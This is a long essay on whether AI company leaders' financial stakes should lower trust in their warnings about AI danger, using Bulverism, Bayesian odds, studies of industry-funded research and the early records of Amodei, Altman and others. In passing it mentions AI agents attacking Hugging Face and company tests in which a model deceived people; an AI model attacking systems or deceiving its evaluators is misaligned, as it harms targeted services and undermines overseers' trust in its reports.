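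Lewis allowed people to discuss the motives behind a belief once they had shown that it was false. Newport more or less follows this rule. He gives a technical argument, which may be mistaken, that enlarging today's language models won't produce superintelligence, and he separately explains why people at Anthropic and OpenAI believe otherwise. Huang's remark on CBS that people who stir up fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" is much closer to Bulver's reasoning. Huang was certain that there was no danger and concluded that those who disagreed must have a hidden motive, though he couldn't say what it was.

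Bulverism is a special case of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim only by where it came from. In *How to Win Every Argument* (2006), Madsen Pirie gives the example of a council that ignores all objections to its new bus timetable because they come from property developers. The developers want to sell houses, but they may also have noticed that the last bus leaves before the last train arrives. A strange origin can also lead to a true belief. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and saw a snake seizing its own tail. Other chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves.

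Critics of AI companies more often use the circumstantial ad hominem, which cites a speaker's job, wealth or connections as a reason to reject what they say. Textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), thought this was too simple. In one of his examples, Wilma tells Bob that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she is the president of a coal company. This is a good reason not to take her account at face value, especially if she had presented herself as neutral, but it doesn't refute her.

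Walton argued that a biased person is less likely to have considered the evidence on both sides. This is a reason to be cautious about what the person says, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Similarly, if a witness has a conviction for lying, a lawyer can reasonably tell the jury not to rely on the witness's word alone, but would be mistaken to conclude from the conviction that the witness is lying now.

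It also matters whether people expect the speaker to be neutral and know about the speaker's interests. Buyers expect a seller to praise the house, but a surveyor who secretly takes a commission from the seller deceives them. By this standard, Wilcox's complaint about grants to journalists is fairer than complaints that Amodei has shares in Anthropic. Amodei's job is public knowledge, but readers expect reporters to be neutral and may not know who pays for their work. Rejecting everything those reporters write before reading it would still be a mistake, a tactic known as poisoning the well.

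### Losing a reason to believe

A careful cynic can accept all of this and, without claiming that AI is safe, still argue that anyone who became worried because Amodei said so has lost the reason for that worry. If a wall looks red to you and you then notice a red lamp shining on it, you can no longer rely on how the wall looks, though it may still be red. Philosophers call the discovery of the lamp an undercutting reason, because it removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite. The best version of the cynical view treats the discovery that a speaker gains from a warning as a reason of this kind.

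Whether pointing to a speaker's motive undermines a belief depends on how much the belief rests on the speaker's word. In *You just believe that because...*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, usually a boy's name. That memory both causes and justifies his belief, so learning that he believes it just because he remembers the name gives him no reason to doubt it.

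White would lose his reason for thinking that the baby is a boy if he discovered that a colleague had made up the name. Discovering instead that he had always hoped Tom would have a son would barely weaken that reason, because his hope does not make the name less likely to be Owen. It might be a reason to check his memory.

White doubts that facts about the origin of a belief have much special power to undermine it. Often disagreement, or something else, undermines the belief instead. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford, as he had, mostly accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. This is unsettling, but where he had studied was not news to Cohen. He should be troubled that equally clever people at Harvard had read the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion.

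Suppose an Anthropic engineer realises that she might worry less about AI if she worked at Meta. She needn't give up her view immediately, especially if she can recheck the evidence and find that it still supports her view. But she should find out why capable people at Meta disagree with her, and be careful about any step in her reasoning that only her colleagues find obvious.

Kelly gives more weight to bias, which he treats as a systematic departure from a standard that a person ought to meet, as when a referee favours one team. He argues that if you have good reason to think your opponent is biased about an issue, you have a powerful undercutting reason to discount both their position and their arguments for it. This supports the careful cynic, but only if the cynic has good reason to think that Amodei is biased about AI. That condition is demanding, because a conflict of interest shows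 only that he has an opportunity to be biased.

Kelly also points out that people tend to judge who is biased based on what they already think is true. Someone who is sure that AI is harmless will see that what they take to be Anthropic's mistakes all lean towards alarm, and will conclude that Anthropic is biased. Someone who is sure that AI is dangerous will, for the same reason, see Nvidia as biased in the opposite direction. *Bias Defended* (Kelly 2024) stands by this account of how accusations of bias work. If the account is right, a cynic who relies on their own view of AI to identify the bias can't then use the bias as further support for that view.

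### Arguments and testimony

Amodei's stake in Anthropic matters much more to some claims in his September essay than to others. Readers can confirm without relying on him that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and they can check for flaws in his argument that companies will find it easier to slow down together than alone, so his stake hardly matters to either. But his forecast of what the next swarm could do rests largely on his own judgement, so his stake matters a great deal when readers decide how far to trust it.

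Yudkowsky explained why in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes. Each makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener named Arthur sensibly thinks Barry's claim is 90 per cent likely to be true and Charles's 10 per cent. Both then present full, equally good technical cases, and Arthur checks the references. Barry's fame now gives his claim a small advantage at most.

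Yudkowsky compares this to a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for 10 per cent of the night, and while it is running there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 10 per cent of 90 per cent, or 9 per cent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and looking at the clock won't change it:

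P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

The vertical bar means "given that". Night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler, so once you know about the sprinkler, you can ignore the night. In the technical phrase, the sprinkler screens off the night. Authority works in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts tend to believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is a sign that good arguments exist. Someone who already has the arguments, and can understand them, no longer needs the sign:

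P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky left motives out of his diagram, but another example in the essay shows where they would go. If you roll two dice, knowing the first doesn't help you predict the second. But if you know that they add up to 7 and learn that the first is 6, you know that the second is 1. A warning also has two possible sources, the arguments for it and the speaker's gain. Once you have heard the warning, learning about the gain makes it less likely that there are good arguments behind it, though how much less depends on the probabilities. This is the careful cynic's point, and it is correct for a listener who has only the warning to go on, but a listener who has examined the arguments doesn't have to guess whether good ones exist.

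Motives still matter a little to someone who can check an argument, because the speaker may have left something out. For example, a company might publish three tests in which its model deceived people. An outside expert could repeat all three, find nothing wrong, and never learn about forty other tests in which the model behaved well. Yudkowsky says of authority that a good expert is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side. A speaker with something to gain may know of it and keep quiet. The speaker's motive is therefore a good reason to ask what is missing, but it has no bearing on whether the three published tests are sound.

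Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later used the distinction to defend their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that building AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, under the question *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, they reply that the schemes of executives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". Whether talking about danger is profitable doesn't affect whether the danger is real. They ask readers to judge the book's arguments that AI will develop drives of its own, that these will probably aim at things nobody intended, and that a superintelligent machine would be able to kill us.

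Yudkowsky and Soares say there is "something to be said" for cynicism about AI executives, and accuse some of being two-faced. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, according to their website, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but did not mention this threat. But Yudkowsky and Soares think it very strange to conclude from executives' dishonesty that AI cannot be dangerous, particularly when the companies routinely play down the danger.

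This decisively answers the claim that a motive makes a warning false. But Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to testimony as well as argument. They say that they were warning against the race to build such AI years before today's AI companies existed, and that prominent academics, whistleblowers and members of Congress are worried too. A cynic may fairly ask what each of these people has to gain, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who have a book to sell. By their own reasoning, their interest in selling it should make no difference to anyone who can judge its arguments.

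Most people, including most newspaper readers, have no good way to tell whether today's training methods would give a very capable AI system goals that its makers did not intend. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the listener understanding the technical arguments, which are "just impressive noises" to someone who doesn't. In the discussion below his essay, he named global warming as an exception to his advice because he thought there was so much evidence that someone who tried to check it personally would do even worse than someone who tried to decide which authority to trust.

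Another reader added in 2024 that audiences often think they understand a technical argument when they don't. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may miss it. Popular cranks are often better performers than experts, and are good at pointing out things that look like flaws to laypeople. A listener who ignores motives and judges only the arguments may therefore be choosing the better speaker.

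So for most of the public, the cynic is right that motives matter. But a listener who can't follow an argument can still find out how people who can follow it have responded. Anthropic publishes much of its reasoning, and Nvidia and Meta employ experts who have good reason to expose any mistake in it. If those experts could only question Anthropic's motives, their failure to find a mistake would count in the argument's favour. But some critics, including LeCun, give technical reasons for thinking the danger is overblown. A listener then has to weigh one group of experts against another, and consider what the critics gain as well.

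### What the people who reassure us stand to gain

People who dismiss AI safety warnings often gain a great deal by doing so. Huang sells chips to AI companies, which would buy fewer of them in a slowdown. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a "profound category error", and his firm invests in AI companies that strict safety laws could hurt. LeCun dismisses warnings from AI companies that compete with the one he runs.

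The same five steps apply to Huang. He gains if people believe that AI is safe, which explains why he says so, and people who speak for gain would say the same thing whether or not it was true. His assurance is therefore no evidence of safety, and so, by the last step, AI is dangerous. Yet when applied to Amodei, the steps led to the conclusion that AI is not dangerous. An argument that leads to opposite conclusions can't be a good one, and a cynic who uses it only against Amodei needs to explain why Huang is exempt.

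Lewis's opponents said that a comfortable parson had every reason to assure poor workers that heaven would reward them. Lewis agreed, and replied that modern people had every reason to convince themselves that no God would judge them. He called Bulverism a "truly democratic game" because everyone can play it all day and it gives no advantage to those who reason.

People on both sides of the debate have a financial motive. If a motive showed that a belief was false, Amodei's warning and its denial would both be false, so a motive is no reason to discount only one side. But this doesn't make Amodei's warning true. Someone who answers "What about your shares?" with "What about yours?" has said nothing about AI, and both speakers could be unreliable. A listener who can trust neither has to rely on the arguments they can follow and on people who have less at stake.

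The two sides may also find it hard to agree on who is biased. Psychologists have found that people readily see bias in others and overlook their own, which Kelly calls the bias blind spot. He argues that an unbiased person is generally in a stronger position to keep their view when accused of bias. His reviewer objects that being unbiased may make someone more likely to be right, but doesn't make it more rational for them to stand firm if they have no independent evidence that they are the unbiased one. One could add, in the reviewer's support, that Amodei and Huang probably each think they are the unbiased one.

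Kelly expects the gap between such people to grow, because those who begin with accurate views will tend to choose reliable sources, which improve their views further, while those who begin with biased views will tend to trust the wrong people. Someone who is already sure that AI warnings are a sales trick may stop reading them and so never see the evidence that would change their mind, and someone sure of doom may dismiss every reassuring expert as a paid optimist.

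The interests on the two sides are rarely equal, so comparing them is better than ignoring everyone. Huang gains directly from reassurance, because fewer worries mean more data centres, which need more chips. Amodei's gain from warnings depends on several further assumptions, for example that fear attracts more customers than it drives away. Judging by interest alone, a listener should be more suspicious of Huang's reassurance than of Amodei's warning. But when Amodei claims that the world is safer if a careful company leads the industry, his interest is as direct as Huang's, and the claim deserves the same suspicion.

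Unequal interests can also count against people who warn. Nadia's job depends on the danger, but a statistics professor who thinks the danger is tiny would lose nothing by changing his mind. If they are equally well informed and give no arguments, a listener has reason to trust the professor more.

But a speaker with no stake can still be wrong. Kelly's reviewer imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and wrongly penalises the attacker whenever a defender steps sideways into the attacker's path. The referee makes this mistake equally often against both teams and doesn't care who wins. The professor could be equally impartial about AI and misjudge it just as consistently, perhaps because he hasn't used a new model since 2023.

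## How much a speaker's interest should lower trust

A speaker who profits from a warning usually deserves less trust than one who doesn't, but may still deserve some. A listener can work out how much with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. The listener has to estimate how often such speakers warn when there is a danger and when there is none. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, but researchers have measured how much interests distort judgement in tobacco research, drug trials and bargaining.

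### From a warning to a probability

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A listener who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is dangerous sees one chance in favour for every four against, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. This starting estimate is the prior. After hearing a warning, the listener multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if AI is dangerous than if it isn't:

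new odds = old odds × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

Suppose the warning comes from an expert who gains nothing either way, and that such experts warn 90 per cent of the time if there is a danger and 10 per cent of the time if there is none. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9, so the odds of danger rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. Odds of 2.25 to 1 are a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69 per cent.

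Now imagine that half of the speakers would warn regardless, because warning pays. If there is no danger, all of that half will warn, along with a tenth of the honest half, which makes 55 per cent. If there is a danger, 95 per cent will warn. The likelihood ratio falls to 95/55, or about 1.7, and the listener ends up at about 30 per cent. The result depends heavily on how many speakers would warn regardless:

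| Speakers who would warn regardless | Warn if there is a danger | Warn if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| One in ten | 91% | 19% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Half | 95% | 55% | 1.7 | 30% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

Even one such speaker in ten makes a warning much weaker evidence, because false alarms nearly double while true warnings hardly increase. This supports the ordinary caution of grade 1. The calculation is the same whether these speakers are lying or have talked themselves into their fears. Selection has the same effect, as with the journalist who calls only charities that hire worried people.

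If all the speakers would warn whether or not AI was dangerous, their warnings carry no information, and the listener should leave the probability of danger at 20 per cent instead of concluding that AI is safe. A warning would count against danger only if such speakers warned more often when AI was safe. If they warned 30 per cent of the time when it was dangerous and 60 per cent when it was safe, the ratio would be 0.5 and the probability of danger would fall to 11 per cent. This could happen if companies hid real faults for fear of lawsuits and talked freely about imaginary ones. But a cynic would need evidence of that pattern, not just evidence that warnings are profitable.

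The starting figure of 20 per cent is only an illustration. Someone who starts at 1 per cent would rise to about 8 per cent after hearing the disinterested expert, and would stay at 1 per cent after a worthless warning. Two people can agree completely about Amodei's motives and still disagree about AI because they held different views of it before he spoke.

### Warnings against the speaker's interest

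Most people who stand to lose by giving a warning will keep quiet even if the danger is real, but hardly any will raise a false alarm. If they warn 30 per cent of the time when there is a danger and 1 per cent when there is none, the likelihood ratio is 30. A warning from one of them raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 20 per cent to about 88 per cent, well above the 69 per cent after the disinterested expert's warning.

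American courts rely on similar reasoning. They generally exclude second-hand statements but make an exception if the original speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

A listener learns much less from the silence of people who would lose by speaking. They keep quiet 70 per cent of the time if there is a danger and 99 per cent of the time if there is none, so their silence lowers the probability of danger only from 20 to 15 per cent. If a company's staff never complain in public, the company may be safe, or the staff may be keeping quiet to protect their jobs.

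The 88 per cent figure depends on false alarms being extremely rare. If 5 per cent of these speakers would warn even if there were no danger, perhaps because they have a grudge against a former employer or a book to sell, the ratio drops to 6 and the probability to 60 per cent. A listener also has to be sure that the warning is against the speaker's interest, which is difficult with the heads of AI companies because they have incentives both to warn and to stay quiet.

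Reassurance can also go against a speaker's interest. In the example where half of the speakers would warn regardless, anyone who says that AI is safe must belong to the honest half. Only 5 per cent of all speakers would say so if AI were dangerous, compared with 45 per cent if it were not. Their reassurance would lower the probability of danger from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, so a safety charity's announcement that the danger had passed would deserve close attention.

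### Several speakers with one interest

Cynics and believers both like to count the experts on their side. Three disinterested experts who judged the question independently would each multiply the odds by 9, and so together by 729. That would raise the listener's confidence from 20 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

Three colleagues at one company are different, because the same interest may affect them all. Suppose there is an even chance that this interest is strong enough to make all three warn whatever they believe, and that otherwise each gives an honest and independent opinion. If AI is dangerous, all three will warn about 86 per cent of the time. If it isn't, they will all warn about 50 per cent of the time, nearly always because of the shared interest.

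The ratio is 1.7, the same as for one colleague alone, because the other two warnings add no evidence. The listener should again end up at about 30 per cent. A listener who treated the three warnings as independent would multiply the odds by 1.7 three times and arrive at 56 per cent.

With ten colleagues the result falls to about 25 per cent. Ten honest experts who are each right 90 per cent of the time would all warn of a real danger only about a third of the time, so complete agreement suggests that something else is making them agree. A listener should therefore give more weight to the number of different interests among the speakers than to the number of speakers. The same applies to investors who all say that AI is safe.

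### How far interests distort judgement elsewhere

Research on passive smoking provides a real example of nearly worthless witnesses. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded in 94 per cent of their reviews that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent for other authors.

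BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with tobacco industry ties were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. That figure is an odds ratio, and they were actually about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them, so readers often could not have known to be careful.

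Passive smoking does cause disease, so authors with tobacco ties were wrong 94 per cent of the time. Even if they would always have called it harmless had it been harmless, the likelihood ratio for that verdict would be only 100/94, or about 1.06, so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Nor was the verdict a reason to think that smoke was dangerous, since they would have said the same if it were harmless.

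Drug trials show a smaller effect. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, in which Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies that had compared more than 8,000 trials. Manufacturer-funded trials were 27 per cent more likely to find that a treatment worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. An earlier version of the review, described in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, had also found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, but the 2017 data were too uncertain to confirm this.

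The 27 per cent figure gives a rough idea of how many speakers might say what suits them whether or not it is true. If half of all independent trials found that a treatment worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored trials would. The result would be the same if about a quarter of sponsored trials were certain to favour the treatment whether or not it worked, and the rest matched independent trials. If a quarter of the people who speak about AI were equally certain to warn, one warning would raise the listener's belief from 20 per cent to about 40 per cent.

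This estimate could be too high or too low. If manufacturers pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, some of the 27 per cent isn't bias. But a chief executive's essay lacks a trial's protocol and control group, so interests may distort it more.

The effect seems to grow with the sponsor's control. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 sponsored trials for which the researchers could tell whether the results favoured the sponsor. The results were favourable in 92 per cent of the trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment, so this doesn't prove that the funding caused the gap.

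Interests can also affect recommendations more than results. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* followed an earlier study by the same team, which compared Cochrane reviews with industry-supported analyses of the same drugs and diseases. The results were similar, but the industry-supported analyses were more likely to recommend the new drug. If AI companies behave the same way, their reports of what a model did in a test deserve more trust than their conclusions about who should build the next model.

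### Bias without a pay cheque

Tobacco companies may have hired authors who already agreed with them. Bargaining experiments avoid this problem by assigning sides at random, as the debating competitions did. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed a series of them about a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000. Participants played the two sides and read the same 27 pages about the accident. Before negotiating, they guessed how much a real judge had awarded based on the same material, and those who came close earned a small reward.

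*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as large as the defendants'. Playing a role for an afternoon was enough to produce this difference, even though all the participants had a reason to guess accurately and knew that the other side had the same documents.

In one version, the researchers let some participants read the case before telling them which side they were on. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that if people process information in a biased way, a role should affect them most while they are reading, because an honest estimate is harder to change afterwards. The results supported this. Only 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles after reading, compared with 28 per cent when they learned them before.

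It helps to ask when a speaker formed an opinion about AI. Someone who studied the danger before having anything to gain from it has probably read the evidence more fairly than someone who first read it as an employee of an AI company or a safety charity. An early opinion only partly protects against bias, though, because anyone who has worked in the field for years has had to judge plenty of new evidence since then.

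Telling the negotiators about the bias made no difference. They expected the other side to show it but seemed to think they themselves were immune. Asking them to write down the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In an experiment with 98 business students, this reduced the average gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

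Professionals show this bias too, though students might be unusually easy to sway. Babcock and Loewenstein also found that teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania had the same bias in what they considered fair. Stark and Milyavsky, who gave a personal injury case to 468 law students, note that earlier research had found self-serving judgements among practising lawyers.

### Industry money in AI research

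There is much less evidence about AI. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), researchers analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The citation impact of industry-funded papers had grown, and those papers cited more recent work and were more insular than papers without such funding. The researchers worry that large technology companies may come to control which topics people study.

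A study of a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), found that research with industry ties had about twice the average impact of independent research. Authors disclose these ties voluntarily, so some may stay hidden.

These figures show that industry-funded research gets more attention, but not whether its conclusions favour the companies that pay for it. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which counted industry affiliations in research on language-processing software, cites studies of medicine and nutrition on that question. Anyone who discounts an AI company's warning by a specific amount is likewise taking that amount from another field.

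A study of AI could copy the Cochrane method. Researchers would collect tests of the same risk by companies, safety charities and people with no stake, and compare how often each group found a danger. The comparison would be most useful if all the groups tested the same models. Otherwise, a company might appear alarmist only because it had access to a more dangerous model.

### Discounting good evidence

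People can also discount a claim too much because of the speaker's interest. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was, through features such as size, blinding and dropout rate. The summaries also either named a large drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or had no funding statement.

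The doctors recognised good research and were most willing to prescribe drugs tested in rigorous trials. But company funding lowered their opinion of a trial's rigour, their confidence in its results and their willingness to prescribe the drug. Compared with no funding statement, the odds ratio for willingness was 0.68, which would reduce an even chance of prescribing a drug to about 40 per cent. Compared with NIH funding, company funding roughly halved the odds.

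Kesselheim said that doctors lowered their trust in high-quality and low-quality industry studies by similar amounts. He made the comment in a press release from his hospital, which Medical Xpress republished as *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012). According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), he and his colleagues thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods. They feared that patients would miss out on useful drugs because doctors distrusted good trials.

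A physician defended the doctors in *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which had published the study. He pointed out that a company can leave a failed trial unpublished, compare its drug with a weak alternative, or report a different outcome from the one it had planned to measure. The published trial may still be large, randomised and blinded, so a reader who judges only the visible methods will miss these choices.

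The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepts that such hidden problems could make the doctors' caution rational, but notes that a few scandals can't show how common these problems are. Lundh and colleagues' review provides better evidence, concluding that standard measures of a trial's quality could not explain why sponsored trials had more favourable results. This weakens Kesselheim's objection, since even a trial that looks rigorous may deserve somewhat less trust because of who funded it.

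The size of the doctors' discount is harder to justify, because nobody knows how much company funding should lower trust in a particular trial. Doctors also don't always apply a discount. Another randomised trial, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence.

The doctors in Kesselheim's study trusted a company's trial less, but they still distinguished a rigorous one from a poor one and were more willing to act on the rigorous one, so they were far from grade 2 of the cynical view.

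### Whether to argue about bias at all

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks most arguments about bias do more harm than good. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, he pointed out that anybody can find a bias behind any opinion. Supporters of settling the moon may have watched too much science fiction, and opponents may simply dislike technology.

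Alexander adds that people mostly notice the biases that work against their own side. In one study he cites, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, which its makers intended to be neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other. He also argues that accusations of bias leave the accused with nothing useful to do. If someone tells him that he holds an opinion only because of his upbringing, he can re-examine it, but it will probably still look right to him.

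The most difficult objection to the cynical view is that the person with the most at stake may also know the most. Amodei can gain from a warning, but he also sees models that the public hasn't seen. Whether his knowledge makes up for his interest depends on how strong that interest is.

Suppose the honest speakers in the earlier example are insiders who warn 98 per cent of the time if there is a danger and 2 per cent of the time if there is none. If one speaker in ten would warn regardless, this extra knowledge raises the final probability from 54 to about 68 per cent, almost as high as for the disinterested expert. If half would warn regardless, it raises the probability only from 30 to 33 per cent, because most false alarms come from speakers who would warn whatever they knew.

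Jiro, a reader of Alexander's post, replied that some of Alexander's examples are not about facts. If a king wants to expel a minority, the harm to that minority is a reason to listen to them. But if a tobacco executive denies that cigarettes are dangerous, the harm to his business has no bearing on whether he is right. The chance that AI will cause a catastrophe is also a question of fact, so Jiro's reply applies to it.

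Alexander was also thinking mainly of two people in an argument, where one accuses the other and both could discuss the evidence instead. Someone reading about Amodei in a newspaper often can't judge the evidence and isn't trying to change his mind. They only need to decide how much to trust him, and they can trust him less without accusing him of anything. Everyone has some bias, but some people have more than others, as the tobacco reviews show.

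Alexander himself accepts arguments about bias that provide surprising information, quantify the bias or point to a less biased source. The tobacco reviews meet all three conditions. The complaint that Amodei owns shares in Anthropic is weaker, because most people who follow AI already know about the shares and nobody has measured their effect on his judgement, though listeners can look for experts with less to gain. Another of Alexander's readers suggested telling people what their bias may have led them to miss and where to find it. A critic who follows this advice would show Amodei a study he has overlooked.

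Alexander thinks people do best when they look for their own biases. A cynic who sets Amodei's warning aside goes back to their own prior, which self-interest may also have shaped. Someone who owns Nvidia shares, relies on Claude at work or would rather not be frightened has a reason to start at 1 per cent instead of 20. Before settling on a number, they could write down the weaknesses in their own case, as Babcock and colleagues asked their negotiators to do.

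## Tests of sincerity applied to the people who warn

Nobody has measured how many people would warn about AI regardless of what they believed, but those who warn have left a record in old blog posts, private emails, resignations and legal filings. This record can help show whether they feared AI before they could benefit from saying so, whether people outside the AI companies share the fear, what they have lost by warning, and whether they act as if they mean it. Cynics have a reply to each test, and some of these replies are good.

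### Beliefs that came before the money

Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI long before he had an AI company. Astral Codex Ten points to a 62-page record of a debate about strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, dated 27 October 2013. At the time, OpenAI did not exist and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. The debate shows he took the subject seriously, but it does not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

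The idea behind his 2026 proposal also predates Anthropic. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he hoped to get the organisations building AI to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who pitched OpenAI's executives on a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

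If Hedley remembers correctly, a man who cared a great deal about OpenAI's commercial success could not see how cooperation would help it. A cynic can answer that OpenAI was then far behind Google, so it would have welcomed any agreement that restrained the leader. By 2026 Anthropic was itself a leader, so the cynic needs a different motive to explain the same idea nine years later.

Elon Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and called for regulatory oversight. He had invested in DeepMind and in a smaller AI company called Vicarious, which he said he did to keep an eye on the technology, so Astral Codex Ten isn't quite right that he had no business ventures in AI at the time. The following year he agreed to give $10 million to AI safety work.

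Altman's record is harder to interpret. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He also wanted governments to regulate it, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He and others launched OpenAI only ten months after the post, and emails that came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shorten that gap further.

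In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". In a lawsuit he filed in 2024, Musk accuses Altman of exploiting his fear of AI to win his trust and money. A cynic can therefore read the February blog post as bait for a rich donor. But Musk runs a competitor to OpenAI, so he is not a neutral witness.

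In another internal email, from January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned his colleagues that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing all their research could help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He wanted OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. Until then, he thought it should share everything, partly because doing so helped with recruitment. Sutskever had little reason to feign fear to his colleagues. But he also treated openness, one of OpenAI's public principles, as a way to attract staff, and cynics suspect that safety talk is used the same way.

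In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman in writing whether building human-level AI was truly his main motivation. If people who worked with him could not tell, outsiders should be cautious about claiming to know.

Musk's lawyers had every reason to look for a message in which Altman admitted that the danger was a story for donors, because it would have been the best evidence in the case. The well-known emails contain nothing like it. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, Coxon wrote that executives soften their words for the press to "sound sensible" but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is hearsay about people he doesn't name, so it deserves less weight than the emails.

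The cynic's best reply is that an early belief doesn't guarantee an honest statement today. A man who gave up meat at twelve and opened a vegetarian restaurant at forty clearly didn't change his diet for the business, but he may still exaggerate the health benefits of his food. Amodei's words from 2013 make it hard to argue that he invented his fear to benefit Anthropic, but they don't show how he chooses what to emphasise in 2026.

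### People with no AI company to sell

Owning shares in an AI company cannot explain why people without such shares fear AI. The largest body of evidence about these people comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The respondents could not have been reacting to Coxon's resignation or the attack on Hugging Face, which happened after they answered.

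*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report from Portfolio, describes how AI Impacts ran its survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was about 18 per cent. Across the three versions of this question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. About a quarter gave at least 25 per cent.

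This version of the survey question sets no deadline and covers more than extinction, since a world in which people survived but permanently lost control of their future would also count. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported a much stronger claim from Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. The survey shows that many researchers share his general worry, but it doesn't show that they agree with his estimate.

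Researchers also disagree widely. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

Small changes in wording can also change forecasts. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Jobs consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the future.

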